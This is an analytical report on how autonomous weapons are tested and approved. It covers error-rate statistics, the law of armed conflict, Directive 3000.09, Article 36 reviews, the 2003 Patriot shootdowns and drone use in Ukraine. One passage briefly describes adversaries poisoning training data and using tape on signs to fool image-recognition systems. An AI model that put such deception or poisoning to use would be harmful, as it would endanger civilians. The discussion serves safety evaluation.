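The software makes mistakes at the same rate per vehicle in both places, so the most useful unit is the encounter with a particular kind of object, as it was for robotaxis and school buses. To count encounters, testers need a record of everything the weapon examined and left alone, but a munition that destroys itself leaves no record unless it transmits one first.

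A test for autonomous weapons also needs to count missed targets, because a weapon that never attacks anything can build up thousands of hours without a wrong engagement. Road tests avoid this problem because a car that doesn't move builds up no miles.

### Legal failure criteria

A weapon is meant to destroy things, so testers have to separate wrong attacks from right ones. Much of that judgment depends on the law of armed conflict, particularly the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions.

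Distinction means that attackers may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Testers can check part of this as they would ordinary image recognition, such as whether software can tell a tank from a bus. But people and objects can gain or lose protection without looking any different. A civilian loses protection while taking a direct part in the fighting, and a soldier too badly wounded to fight gains it. A lorry carrying shells may look the same from above as one carrying bread.

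Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. An attack on a tank that would be lawful in an empty field may be unlawful beside a crowded school. Its legality also depends on how much the tank matters to the commander's plan, which no sensor can detect. There is no agreed formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so competent lawyers can disagree about the same strike, and testers have no agreed set of correct answers. Because the rule applies to what the attacker expected, a strike that kills civilians can be lawful, and one that happens to hurt nobody can be unlawful. Casualty counts therefore don't show how often attacks break the rule.

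The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm. They must also call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful, and warn civilians when circumstances permit. People do much of this work before launch, so a wrong engagement may result from poor planning even if the weapon worked as designed.

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by counting a narrower kind of failure on a test range, such as attacks on objects outside the class that the commander authorised. A good result shows that the weapon attacks only what fits its target description, but the commander still has to decide whether attacking everything that fits would be lawful at that place and time. People would also call some lawful attacks failures. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a report on whether autonomous military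 systems can work together, warns that a drone might strike a lawful combatant whom any moral soldier would have spared.

### Establishing what happened

After a robotaxi crash, investigators usually have the car, its sensor logs and people to interview. After a strike, the weapon is gone, the site may be in enemy hands, and both sides have reasons to mislead. During the 1991 Gulf War, the United States bombed an Iraqi plant with an English sign identifying it as a baby milk factory. The Americans reported the sign was a ruse and the plant was a biological weapons facility. Cummings says people still dispute whether the plant was a legitimate target, in the 2025 position paper *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control*.

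Unresolved cases can make an error rate meaningless. Suppose investigators look into 1,000 strikes and establish that 600 were lawful and two were not, but cannot decide about the other 398. The rate of unlawful strikes is then between 0.2% and 40%. An army that treats every unresolved case as lawful would report 0.2%. Crash researchers also have missing data, but they can estimate how many crashes go unreported and adjust for it. To do the same for strikes, investigators would need a sample of resolved cases that resemble the unresolved ones.

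### Human error without a denominator

Soldiers also attack the wrong people, and armed forces investigate some of these cases. But nobody has a count of the times soldiers looked at a person or vehicle and correctly held their fire. Without that count, researchers cannot turn the known mistakes into an error rate to compare an autonomous weapon against.

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, would reject the comparison even if the data existed. They argue that AI fails differently from humans, and in unpredictable ways, so average human performance is the wrong threshold. They want society to decide how much risk is acceptable through democratic debate, as they say it did for nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on such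 a threshold for military AI.

Despite their objection, the human comparison still has some use, since the alternative to an autonomous weapon may be a frightened soldier choosing the same targets. But the objection shows why an average is not enough. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study for the Pentagon by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), points out that machines with the same design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly at the same time.

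Suppose 1,000 soldiers each make one decision, with an independent one-in-1,000 chance of attacking wrongly. On average, they make one wrong attack in total, and the chance of more than five is about one in 1,700. Now suppose 1,000 copies of a weapon meet the same unfamiliar object, with a one-in-1,000 chance that they all misidentify it and attack wrongly, and that otherwise none do. The average is again one wrong attack, but any failure produces 1,000 wrong attacks at once.

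### A battlefield that nobody can sample

A robotaxi company can learn the operational profile of San Francisco by driving on the streets where its cars will carry passengers, and it keeps adding to the sample once the service is running. In peacetime, nobody knows where the next war will be, who will fight it or how many civilians will remain near the fighting, so a weapons developer cannot sample those conditions in advance. Sparrow and colleagues conclude that statistical sampling of missions and environments will not work, because the relevant distributions are likely to be unknown "even in the absence of an adversary".

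Earlier wars are an unreliable substitute. An April 2026 paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) describes what happened to Maven, the Pentagon's software for finding objects in drone footage. Maven's representative training data came at first from the American war in Afghanistan. When the Pentagon tried to monitor refugees with it after Russia invaded Ukraine, the software was of little use, and its training data had to be supplemented with satellite images of Ukraine.

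An enemy makes this problem much worse. ARI describes how an enemy could tamper with training data so that software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, or the reverse. An enemy could also alter the objects the software has to recognize. Researchers have made an image-recognition system classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign by putting pieces of tape on the sign. An enemy doesn't have to understand a weapon fully to exploit it this way, since trial and error may be enough.

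A surprise that occurs once in a billion miles on public roads stays about that rare after a car encounters it. But if an opponent discovers a comparable weakness in a weapon, soldiers along the whole front can trigger it repeatedly within days. Estimating unseen problems from those that have occurred only once therefore also fails, because that method assumes the old rates will continue.

### Why clean trials give no bound in war

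The distance calculations for cars require trials that are independent (no result affects or predicts another) and identically distributed (all come from the same mix of situations).

On a test range, engineers can arrange both reasonably well. By the zero-failure formula, about 3,000 trials without a wrong engagement show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in 1,000 for the mix they tested. The rate in war is a different average:

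wartime rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the weapon's failure rate in one condition, and each w is the share of wartime engagements that happen in that condition. The engineers chose the shares used in the test. An opponent who finds the condition with the highest failure rate will try to increase its share, which pushes the wartime failure rate towards that highest value, whatever the average was in the test.

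Suppose partly camouflaged vehicles made up 1% of the trials, or about 30. With so few trials, the weapon could still fail 10% of the time in that condition. If the opponent makes such vehicles half of what the weapon meets, the wartime failure rate could be 5%, or 50 times the bound. The failure rate for a deception missing from the trials could be as high as 100%. Another 100,000 trials without a failure, using the old mix, would tighten the bound on the old average but would provide no information about the new deception.

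Attacks also aren't independent trials, because an opponent learns from the first ones before facing the next. Trials on a test range may not be independent either. If engineers run 3,000 trials at 100 sites without a failure, and whether the weapon fails depends entirely on the site, those trials are equivalent to only 100 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate is then about 3%, thirty times the 0.1% that 3,000 independent trials would give. Robotaxis have a milder version of this problem when hundreds of them drive through the same storm.

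### Three million trials

Engineers could try to stay ahead of the opponent by establishing a separate bound for every combination of conditions. Suppose they choose five factors, with four levels of each: terrain, light and weather, type of target, number of civilians nearby, and the opponent's countermeasures. That gives 4⁵, or 1,024, combinations. If each combination needs about 3,000 trials, the total is roughly 3 million, all without a wrong engagement. A test range running ten trials a day would take about 840 years to complete them.

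Spreading the original 3,000 trials across all the combinations doesn't help much. Each combination would get about three trials, and three trials without a failure only show that the failure rate for that combination is below 63%.

Three million is also too few for 95% confidence that all 1,024 bounds hold at once. With so many separate tests, some dangerous combinations would probably pass by luck. A simple correction for this raises the total to about 10 million.

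In practice, testers pool results across conditions, which is valid if they have good reason to expect the weapon to behave the same way in each. A mechanical fuse cannot detect whether it is over sand or grass, so testers can count trials over both together unless the ground affects the impact. If failures can only become more common as range increases, testers can concentrate on the longest range and apply the upper bound on the failure rate there to shorter ranges. They can also pool all results to estimate the average failure rate across a known mix of conditions, as robotaxi companies do, but the estimate applies only if the weapon will meet that mix.

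Testers can also reduce the number of tests by covering combinations of only a few factors at a time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) describes this as one of several established methods. With five factors at four levels each, 16 well-chosen tests include every pair of levels from different factors at least once, and 64 include every set of three. This efficiently finds faults that need only two or three conditions to coincide, but it can miss a fault that needs four, and it doesn't put a bound on the failure rate in the untested combinations.

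Learned software makes pooling test results harder to justify. A few pieces of tape can change what a network recognises, so good results in two similar scenes do not guarantee a good result in a third. Sparrow and colleagues say that the possible states of complex autonomous systems are too numerous and nonlinear for traditional experimental design to guarantee adequate coverage. Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020), in *Trustworthy Autonomy*, also from IDA, add that testers cannot draw conclusions about untested scenarios when the system is a black box. Testers need to know what drives the system's decisions, but manufacturers' proprietary claims have already kept them from learning this about several systems.

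Countermeasures are the hardest factor to pool, because the four levels on the list are only the ones the testers know about, and the opponent will be looking for others.

### Evidence that expires

A car company needs new evidence when it changes the software or the city, but a weapon can need new evidence even when only the enemy has changed. Porter and colleagues suggest measuring how quickly opponents can find ways to exploit a system and how quickly its developers can respond. If an enemy needs two weeks to defeat each version and the developer needs six weeks to field a fix, the weapon is vulnerable for six of every eight weeks. At ten trials a day, 3,000 trials take 300 days, so the developer would have to field fixes long before it finished testing any one version.

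Some military software also changes without an update. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and examined how their assumptions hold up for AI agents, meaning software that pursues a goal over many steps, uses tools and may keep a memory. One assumption is that repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process. In an agent, each step affects the next, so an early variation can alter the whole run. An agent that remembers past runs is no longer quite the system the testers examined, even if its version number is the same. The study covers command and control, where software helps commanders follow events and plan, so it doesn't apply directly to a munition with fixed software. It would apply to a weapon that took its targets from such an agent.

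Testing weapons one at a time can miss failures that arise when they operate together. CNAS describes a hypothetical case in 2035 in which two munitions from different manufacturers approach the same vehicle. One classifies it as an enemy tank and the other, with equal certainty, as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents a human from resolving the conflict. Each munition may have passed its own trials, but nobody tested what the two would do if their classifications conflicted. An army with ten types of autonomous system would have 45 pairs to test, before considering larger groups.

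### From self-driving failures to weapons

Despite these differences, Mary Cummings believes weapons developers can learn a good deal from self-driving cars. Militaries rarely disclose how their AI performs, so in her 2026 paper she uses the cars as the nearest source of public data. She judged that most of the car crashes she classified came from failures developers had not anticipated. She argues that weapons probably have unanticipated failures too, because they increasingly use the same kind of computer vision. Remote staff can help robotaxis in difficult situations, but weapons move too fast for people to supervise them meaningfully.

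Cummings concludes that people have to exercise control earlier, by certifying the weapon before anyone uses it. Simulation alone is not enough for that, since it may never expose the kind of hidden failures that physical use revealed in cars. She therefore wants countries to invest in physical test ranges and agree on shared test protocols. She opposes a general ban because the AI in weapons is also used in home devices and aircraft route planning. She also considers bans impractical, citing the countries that did not join the Ottawa Convention against anti-personnel mines.

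The first step is reasonable for weapons with learned perception. But she also says that the vast majority of AI in weapons today follows hand-written rules, and the crashes of learned driving systems are weaker evidence about such weapons.

Her case for test ranges is partly right. A range can show that low sun blinds a camera or that dust interferes with a laser, effects that a simulator may get wrong. But car developers also had closed tracks, and the failures she describes emerged on public streets. A range would probably not produce a crash like the one in which a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, unless somebody had thought to stage it. If weapons resemble cars in this respect, many of their unexpected failures will first appear in combat. This conclusion is more pessimistic than hers, and it makes limits on early use at least as important as better ranges.

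The claim about human oversight is true of some weapons, since nobody has time to study a missile that will hit the ship in a few seconds. But a munition that circles for an hour with a working radio link leaves time to ask an operator before it attacks. If the enemy jams the link, no human can make the decision. ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defence. It cites research suggesting that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness of a situation and gain little after about seven. One of the cited studies measured how long drivers need to understand the traffic around an automated car. Five seconds may be enough to veto an obvious mistake, but it is hardly enough to weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

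The argument against a ban is weaker, because governments can ban one use of a technology without banning the technology itself. They prohibit chemical weapons and still have chemical industries. Cummings herself proposed a limited ban in her 2025 paper, which called for a moratorium on using generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, to control any weapon. The moratorium would last until developers can model and predict the system's hallucinations, or fabricated answers.

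Much of her evidence on generative AI is out of date. The 2025 paper relies heavily on tests of GPT-4, a model released in 2023, which in one study planned successfully in only about 12% of attempts. In a sentence about GPT-4, the 2026 paper gives 53% as the best accuracy in spatial reasoning, but the 2025 paper shows that this figure came from image generators such as DALL-E. Current models are far better at mathematics and planning, so these scores can't show what today's models are unable to do.

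She also overstates randomness when she writes that neural networks give different outputs every time they run on the same input. Chatbots often do, because they choose words partly at random, but a fixed object detector normally gives the same answer to the same image. However, a slight change to the image can produce a very different answer.

Her conclusion that generative AI is hard to certify doesn't depend on the old scores, because a model that solves harder problems may still fail unpredictably. Someone approving a weapon needs to know how often the model will fail in that use. Writing about newer systems in August 2026, Richard and colleagues still find that the documented test methods cannot support broad claims about how an agent will behave in service. They consider narrower claims possible if the methods mature and other conditions are met, including a bounded mission.

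### What bounded uses can show

Ships have carried automatic guns, such as the American Phalanx, against incoming missiles for decades. ARI describes such older defences as following fixed rules that engineers can trace. Sparrow and colleagues say that systems using simple thresholds or a few sensors pose no new testing problem, because they have few possible states to test. A missile approaching a ship is also easier to define than an enemy fighter in a town. It is small, fast and heading for the ship, and very few civilian objects over open water fit that description. Approaching objects are the natural unit of exposure, and testers can create more of them by firing target missiles.

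An enemy can make missiles weave or arrive in larger numbers, so the hit rate measured in trials may not hold in war. To cause a wrong engagement, the enemy would have to make a civilian aircraft look and move like a missile, which is much harder. A bound on wrong engagements at sea is therefore more likely to hold in war than a bound on missed targets.

This reply is strong as long as the conditions hold, but it weakens near a busy airport or if learned software replaces the simple rules. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and Its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, 2025) objects that existing frameworks do not distinguish weapons using modern AI from conventional autonomous ones, and proposes a definition based on behaviour. Without that distinction, a manufacturer could cite the long record of ship defences as evidence that a drone that searches a city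 is safe.

Militaries also certify ordinary munitions without testing every one. If inspectors take 300 fuses at random from a batch of 10,000 and all of them work, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the batch is faulty. This works because fuses vary in manufacture and random selection samples that variation. Copies of the same software do not vary in that way, so testing 300 weapons that run it in one scene would reveal faulty cameras or wiring but would be close to a single test of the software's decisions. To test those decisions more widely, inspectors would have to sample situations, which is the original difficulty.

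Armed forces already accept analysis of very dangerous failures when trials are impossible. Sparrow and colleagues note that systems containing explosives enter service after analysts estimate the chance of a catastrophe at below one in a million or one in 10 million, which nobody could run enough tests to confirm. A weapon can therefore be acceptable without statistical proof of its safety. But explosives engineers can rely on well-understood physics and chemistry, and there is no comparable theory for predicting when a neural network will mistake a bus for a missile launcher.

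Human mistakes are also a serious argument for automation. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was a fighter descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded it climbing. Better use of this data might have prevented those deaths.

Testers can compare people and weapons directly in an exercise, without knowing the human error rate in war. Suppose both face the same 2,000 staged encounters, and soldiers attack wrongly in 40 while the weapon does so in 10. That is good evidence that the weapon is better in those encounters. The result would carry over to war only if soldiers and weapons coped equally well with new deceptions, and they probably would not. Soldiers who discover a trick can warn others by radio the same day, while the weapon may need new software. But tired soldiers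 under fire may also do much worse than they did in the exercise, so the exercise could either overstate or understate the weapon's advantage.

Limits on place, time and target type are the closest equivalent to a car's operational design domain. A commander might allow a munition to attack only one type of radar, inside a ten-kilometre square of open sea, for 30 minutes. In the earlier example, these limits fix the terrain, the target and the number of civilians, leaving 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of weather and countermeasures, so the number of trials falls from 3 million to about 48,000. If there were good reasons to pool results across combinations, that could fall to a few thousand, which a well-funded programme could manage. The limits also make the legal judgement easier, since the commander can assess the expected civilian harm for one known area and a short period.

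A robotaxi company mostly chooses where its cars go, and the streets do not change in response. A commander can choose the square and the half hour, but the enemy influences what is inside. A civilian ferry could enter after launch, or the enemy could put the radar on a ship carrying prisoners. If the enemy interferes with satellite navigation, the munition may not detect that it has left the square. Shorter missions and smaller areas make these problems less likely, but they also make the weapon less useful. A commander who relies on such limits needs information about the area as current as Waymo needs about floods, and has to get it while the enemy tries to prevent that.

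## How autonomous weapons are tested and approved

Armed forces approve autonomous weapons based on legal reviews, engineering tests, field exercises and the judgement of senior officials. They do not publish failure rates for these weapons as Waymo does for its cars.

| Procedure | What it examines | Evidence it produces |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons review | Whether the law allows the weapon | A legal opinion, usually confidential |
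| Developmental testing | Whether the weapon meets its specification | Measurements from laboratories, simulations and ranges |
| Operational testing | Whether ordinary troops can use it in realistic conditions | Results from a limited number of staged missions |
| Senior review (United States) | Whether the design, tests and training are good enough | A decision by three officials |
| Monitoring after fielding | Whether the weapon or its surroundings have changed | Field data, if the weapon can record and return them |

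### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States has published more of its procedure than most countries. The main document is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The 2023 version requires "rigorous hardware and software verification and validation" and realistic tests. Verification checks whether engineers built the weapon to its specification, and validation checks whether the weapon does what its users need.

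The tests have to provide "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This requirement is right, but trials on a range cannot fully meet it, because testers can only stage the countermeasures they know about. The directive does not set a confidence level, a number of trials or a maximum rate of mistaken attacks. It puts an under secretary in charge of research priorities that include setting minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

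Its definitions help testers decide what to count. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target, including civilian harm beyond what the law and their orders allow. A failure can result from jamming, decoys or an unexpected situation as well as from a software error, so a manufacturer cannot excuse a failure by blaming the enemy. The definition of failure also rules out minimizing risk by never engaging targets.

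After a weapon's first operational tests, any further change needs appropriate testing "to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded". If the change adds an operating state, such as searching, tracking or attacking, testers must test that state. If it alters how the weapon moves between states, they may have to repeat the operational test of the whole system. This approach suits conventional software better than learned software, because retraining an image-recognition network could change which vehicles the weapon mistakes for tanks without changing any of these states. The retrained weapon would still have to be retested, but testers have to decide how much retesting is enough.

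The directive also requires tests of whether engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, so that they can correct unintended behaviour.

On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The deadline was 3 September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version.

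### The senior review

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Before fielding, the officials must confirm, among other things, that the tests covered realistic conditions and possible enemy action, that someone is monitoring for changes, and that lawyers have finished their review. A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those already approved. If only the surroundings change, the directive requires monitoring to identify when the weapon needs more tests, but does not explicitly require a new senior review.

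Many weapons do not need this review. One exemption covers operator-supervised defences that protect ships, vehicles or bases against sudden or massed attacks. Another covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A law summarised by AGORA, a database of AI legislation, requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and the expected duration.

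Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends partly on how the military intends to use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the American company Anduril. The drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but in 2023 the company's chief executive said that an operator still made the final decision to attack. A weapon can therefore be semi-autonomous because of how people operate it, even if its software could do more.

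The term "specific target group" is also unclear. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a formation of tanks, and the formation scatters before the drones arrive. Just Security points out that the directive does not settle whether the drones may search the area for individual tanks. If they may, testers have to find out how well the software distinguishes those tanks from every other vehicle in the area, which is a much harder test than following a formation already in view.

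Outsiders know little about how the senior review works, and the lack of any public example makes it hard to judge how demanding it would be. In 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The Pentagon told Bloomberg in June 2026 that its AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets". But it also says in its revised targeting doctrine that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

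### What a weapons review can establish

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires each state that has joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. More than 170 states have joined, including Russia, China and Ukraine. Only a minority are known to have a standing review procedure, among them Australia, Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. The United States has not joined the protocol but has reviewed its weapons since the 1970s under its own policy. States do not have to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them.

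Lawyers reviewing an ordinary bomb first check whether a treaty bans it, then whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether troops can aim it at a military target and limit its effects. They do not have to predict whether a pilot will choose the right building, because the pilot is responsible for that decision. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that decision, so the lawyers need to know how often it will attack the wrong target in the places the military expects to use it.

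The information reviewers need may not exist when they need it. A review should start early in development, before there is a working weapon to test. Later tests may cover only a few conditions, and a manufacturer may treat the details of its software as a trade secret. A country that buys a weapon from abroad has to do its own review, but the seller may not share its test data, and a small country may have no range for repeating the tests. Retraining the software can then make the data out of date.

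Lawyers face a difficult judgement even when the test data are good. Suppose a weapon examines 200 civilian vehicles on a range without attacking any. By the rule of three, it could still wrongly attack 1.5% of such vehicles. In a town where it examined 20,000, that would be 300 wrong attacks. The law does not specify an acceptable rate, so reviewers can use the figure only alongside a description of where and how the weapon will operate. Approval for use on the open sea should not count as approval for use in a town.

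The Pentagon is trying to speed up some of these reviews. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 covers weapons against drones, some of which are autonomous. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, lawyers should finish a review within ten days of receiving the information they need. The Pentagon reissued the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Ten days may be enough for a net-throwing device with a design the lawyers already know, but it leaves no time to order more trials if the error rates are missing.

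The same memo requires approvers to use test results from another service or agency when commanders face the same threat, and forbids a service from repeating a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. This can save months, but a defence that worked safely at a desert base may behave differently beside an airport, just as a robotaxi's safety record may not carry over to a new city. Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay against the risk of using the weapon, which is reasonable while drones are attacking their troops. If testing suggests a low or manageable risk, approvers can issue time-limited permission while the paperwork continues.

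### Developmental and operational tests

In developmental testing, engineers check whether each part of a weapon works, first in laboratories and simulations and later on a range. They might show a drone's camera thousands of images of vehicles, then fly the drone without explosives to see whether it stays inside its permitted area. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use a nearly finished weapon in staged missions, often against other troops who play the enemy. These tests can reveal that operators misread the display or trust the weapon too much.

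Staged missions are expensive, so there are rarely enough of them to measure a low error rate. Thirty missions without a wrong attack would show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of wrong attacks is below about 10% per mission. Testers therefore have to combine the missions with simulations and component tests, as car developers do in a safety case.

The first difficulty is finding out which weapons contain AI. Porter and colleagues recount that the Pentagon's AI centre asked programmes that used AI to identify themselves and received no replies, although it had counted several hundred itself. CNAS's *Safe and Effective* (2025) proposes identifying such systems by the features that make them hard to test, instead of by a general definition of AI or by what manufacturers report. It also recommends that contracts require manufacturers to disclose which parts use AI techniques, so that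 testers do not encounter "hidden AI".

CNAS also recommends that the Pentagon give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools, and turn its principles for responsible AI into things testers can measure. Measurable principles are necessary because the central phrase in Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", doesn't specify what counts as a pass. Neither does Britain's "appropriate human oversight" or NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army site. Testers could measure the share of staged wrong targets that operators notice and veto in the time available.

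Congress created the Pentagon's independent test office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 because it did not trust the armed services to judge their own weapons. In December 2024 the office issued a manual on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The manual partly addresses the complaint in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that Directive 3000.09 lacks specific testing protocols for AI.

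In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He said a review had found redundant work and the changes would save more than $300 million a year. The armed services still carry out their own tests, but under Directive 3000.09, the office sets standards for realistic tests, approves the test plans of major programmes and decides what data to collect after fielding. With half the staff, it can examine fewer of those programmes in depth.

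For an October 2026 report, Congress's audit office, the GAO, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Without monitoring, nobody would learn that a new enemy tactic had made the old test results useless. The Pentagon division that helps teams apply the responsible AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts.

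Responsibility for testing is also shifting toward the people who will use the weapons. The Pentagon plans to create a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* names one task force as the organisation to watch for operational testing, training and deployment. Having one group do all three can shorten the time between finding a fault and fixing it, but it also gives the people who want the weapon in service a large say in whether it passes.

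In a dispute in February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to drop contract terms against their use in fully autonomous weapons, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* recounts. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the most advanced AI models were not yet reliable enough for that purpose and offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them. He did not give a failure rate or a test that a sufficiently reliable model would have to pass. His statement concerned large general-purpose models, which some autonomous weapons may use but which differ from a small network trained only to recognise radars.

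### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon happened during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when American Patriot air defence systems shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them by how they fly. It can recommend that its crew fire, or fire automatically.

On 23 March a British Tornado was descending on its return to base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the classification rules covered many such missiles from around the world and were so broad that a descending Tornado fitted them. The board thought the rules should have been based on the missiles Iraq was known to have.

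The battery sent a radio query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The board thought that the Tornado's identification equipment had probably lost power. Other units might have recognised the aircraft, but the battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado. The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

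The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot mistook the radar for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt.

On 2 April the Patriot system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. An officer ordered the launchers from standby to ready, and because the system was in automatic mode, it fired two interceptors without a separate order to fire. They struck a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the first version of Directive 3000.09, describes the incident in his book *Army of None*.

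The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance in January 2005. It found that the identification system had performed very poorly, that Patriot and other air defence systems did not share information well, and that Patriot's largely automatic operation was a poor match for the war. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, in which crews would have no time to examine each target. In the war, Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The Iraqi air force did not fly, so almost all the aircraft in the air were friendly.

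Peacetime tests could not easily have reproduced about 60 Patriot units working near one another among thousands of friendly flights, some with faulty identification equipment. But some of the weaknesses were already known, and more testing would not have helped unless somebody acted on the results. The board noted that the identification problem had appeared in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who spent decades studying how crews use Patriot, wrote that operational tests had also shown the system misclassifying aircraft.

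The failure rate calculated from the two shootdowns also depends heavily on the denominator. Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 coalition sorties, but they fired at 11 real or supposed threats in total, so 18% of their engagements killed friendly aircrew. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriots had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, which makes the rate per observation tiny. It pointed out that even a very unlikely failure could be expected with that much exposure.

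If testers had sent 3,000 friendly aircraft past a Patriot under the average conditions of that war, they would have had only a 14% chance of seeing a shootdown. To support a claim that the rate was no higher than in the war, they would have needed about 61,500 flights without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew. But they could have found the Tornado problem in a handful of flights by having a friendly aircraft with its identification equipment switched off descend towards an isolated battery. For this kind of fault, a reviewer can learn more by asking what happens when several things go wrong together than by running many routine trials.

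Under Directive 3000.09, a system like Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption for supervised defences. People also supervised Patriot in 2003, but they had little time, and their training gave them good reason to trust the system.

### What recent combat adds

In Ukraine, both sides use drones that can continue towards a target after jamming cuts the operator's link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, reported in March 2025 that such guidance had raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. One or two drones could then do what had taken eight or nine. These are rough estimates, not the results of a controlled trial, but the improvement is large enough to be credible.

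Success in these tests means hitting a target, usually one that a person has chosen. If a drone stays locked on to a truck for the last few hundred metres of its flight, that shows its tracking works, but not whether it can tell a military truck from a civilian one.

Fewer documented cases involve drones that select their own targets. Just Security describes the V2U, a Russian munition that Ukrainian intelligence says can select and attack targets without an operator. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* recounts a Russian drone strike on a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 that killed three civilians. According to a *New York Times* investigation, people directed the drone to the station, and its software then selected what to hit, apparently propane tanks. Investigators had recovered a small Nvidia computer and what seemed to be image-recognition software from the wreckage.

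The software may have done what its makers intended. If the station was a civilian object, sending the drone there was the unlawful decision, and better image recognition would not have prevented the deaths. Investigators can tell from wreckage that a weapon was able to select a target, but not how often it selects the wrong one.

Ukraine has much more data than these single cases provide. By late 2024 a Ukrainian system called OCHI had collected about two million hours of video from more than 15,000 drone crews. In July 2025 the government's defence technology agency, Brave1, invited foreign companies to send weapons for trials at the front and receive reports on the results. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said Ukraine would let allies train AI models on its combat data.

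The video resembles a car company's archive of recorded drives. Engineers can run new software on it and check whether the software detects a tank under a net or in smoke, with real dirt on the lens and real enemy deception. The footage is probably the best material available for testing perception in that war. It cannot show how the enemy would have reacted to a different decision, just as recorded drives cannot show how other drivers would have reacted. It also records the terrain, vehicles and tactics of only one war, and the tactics change within months.

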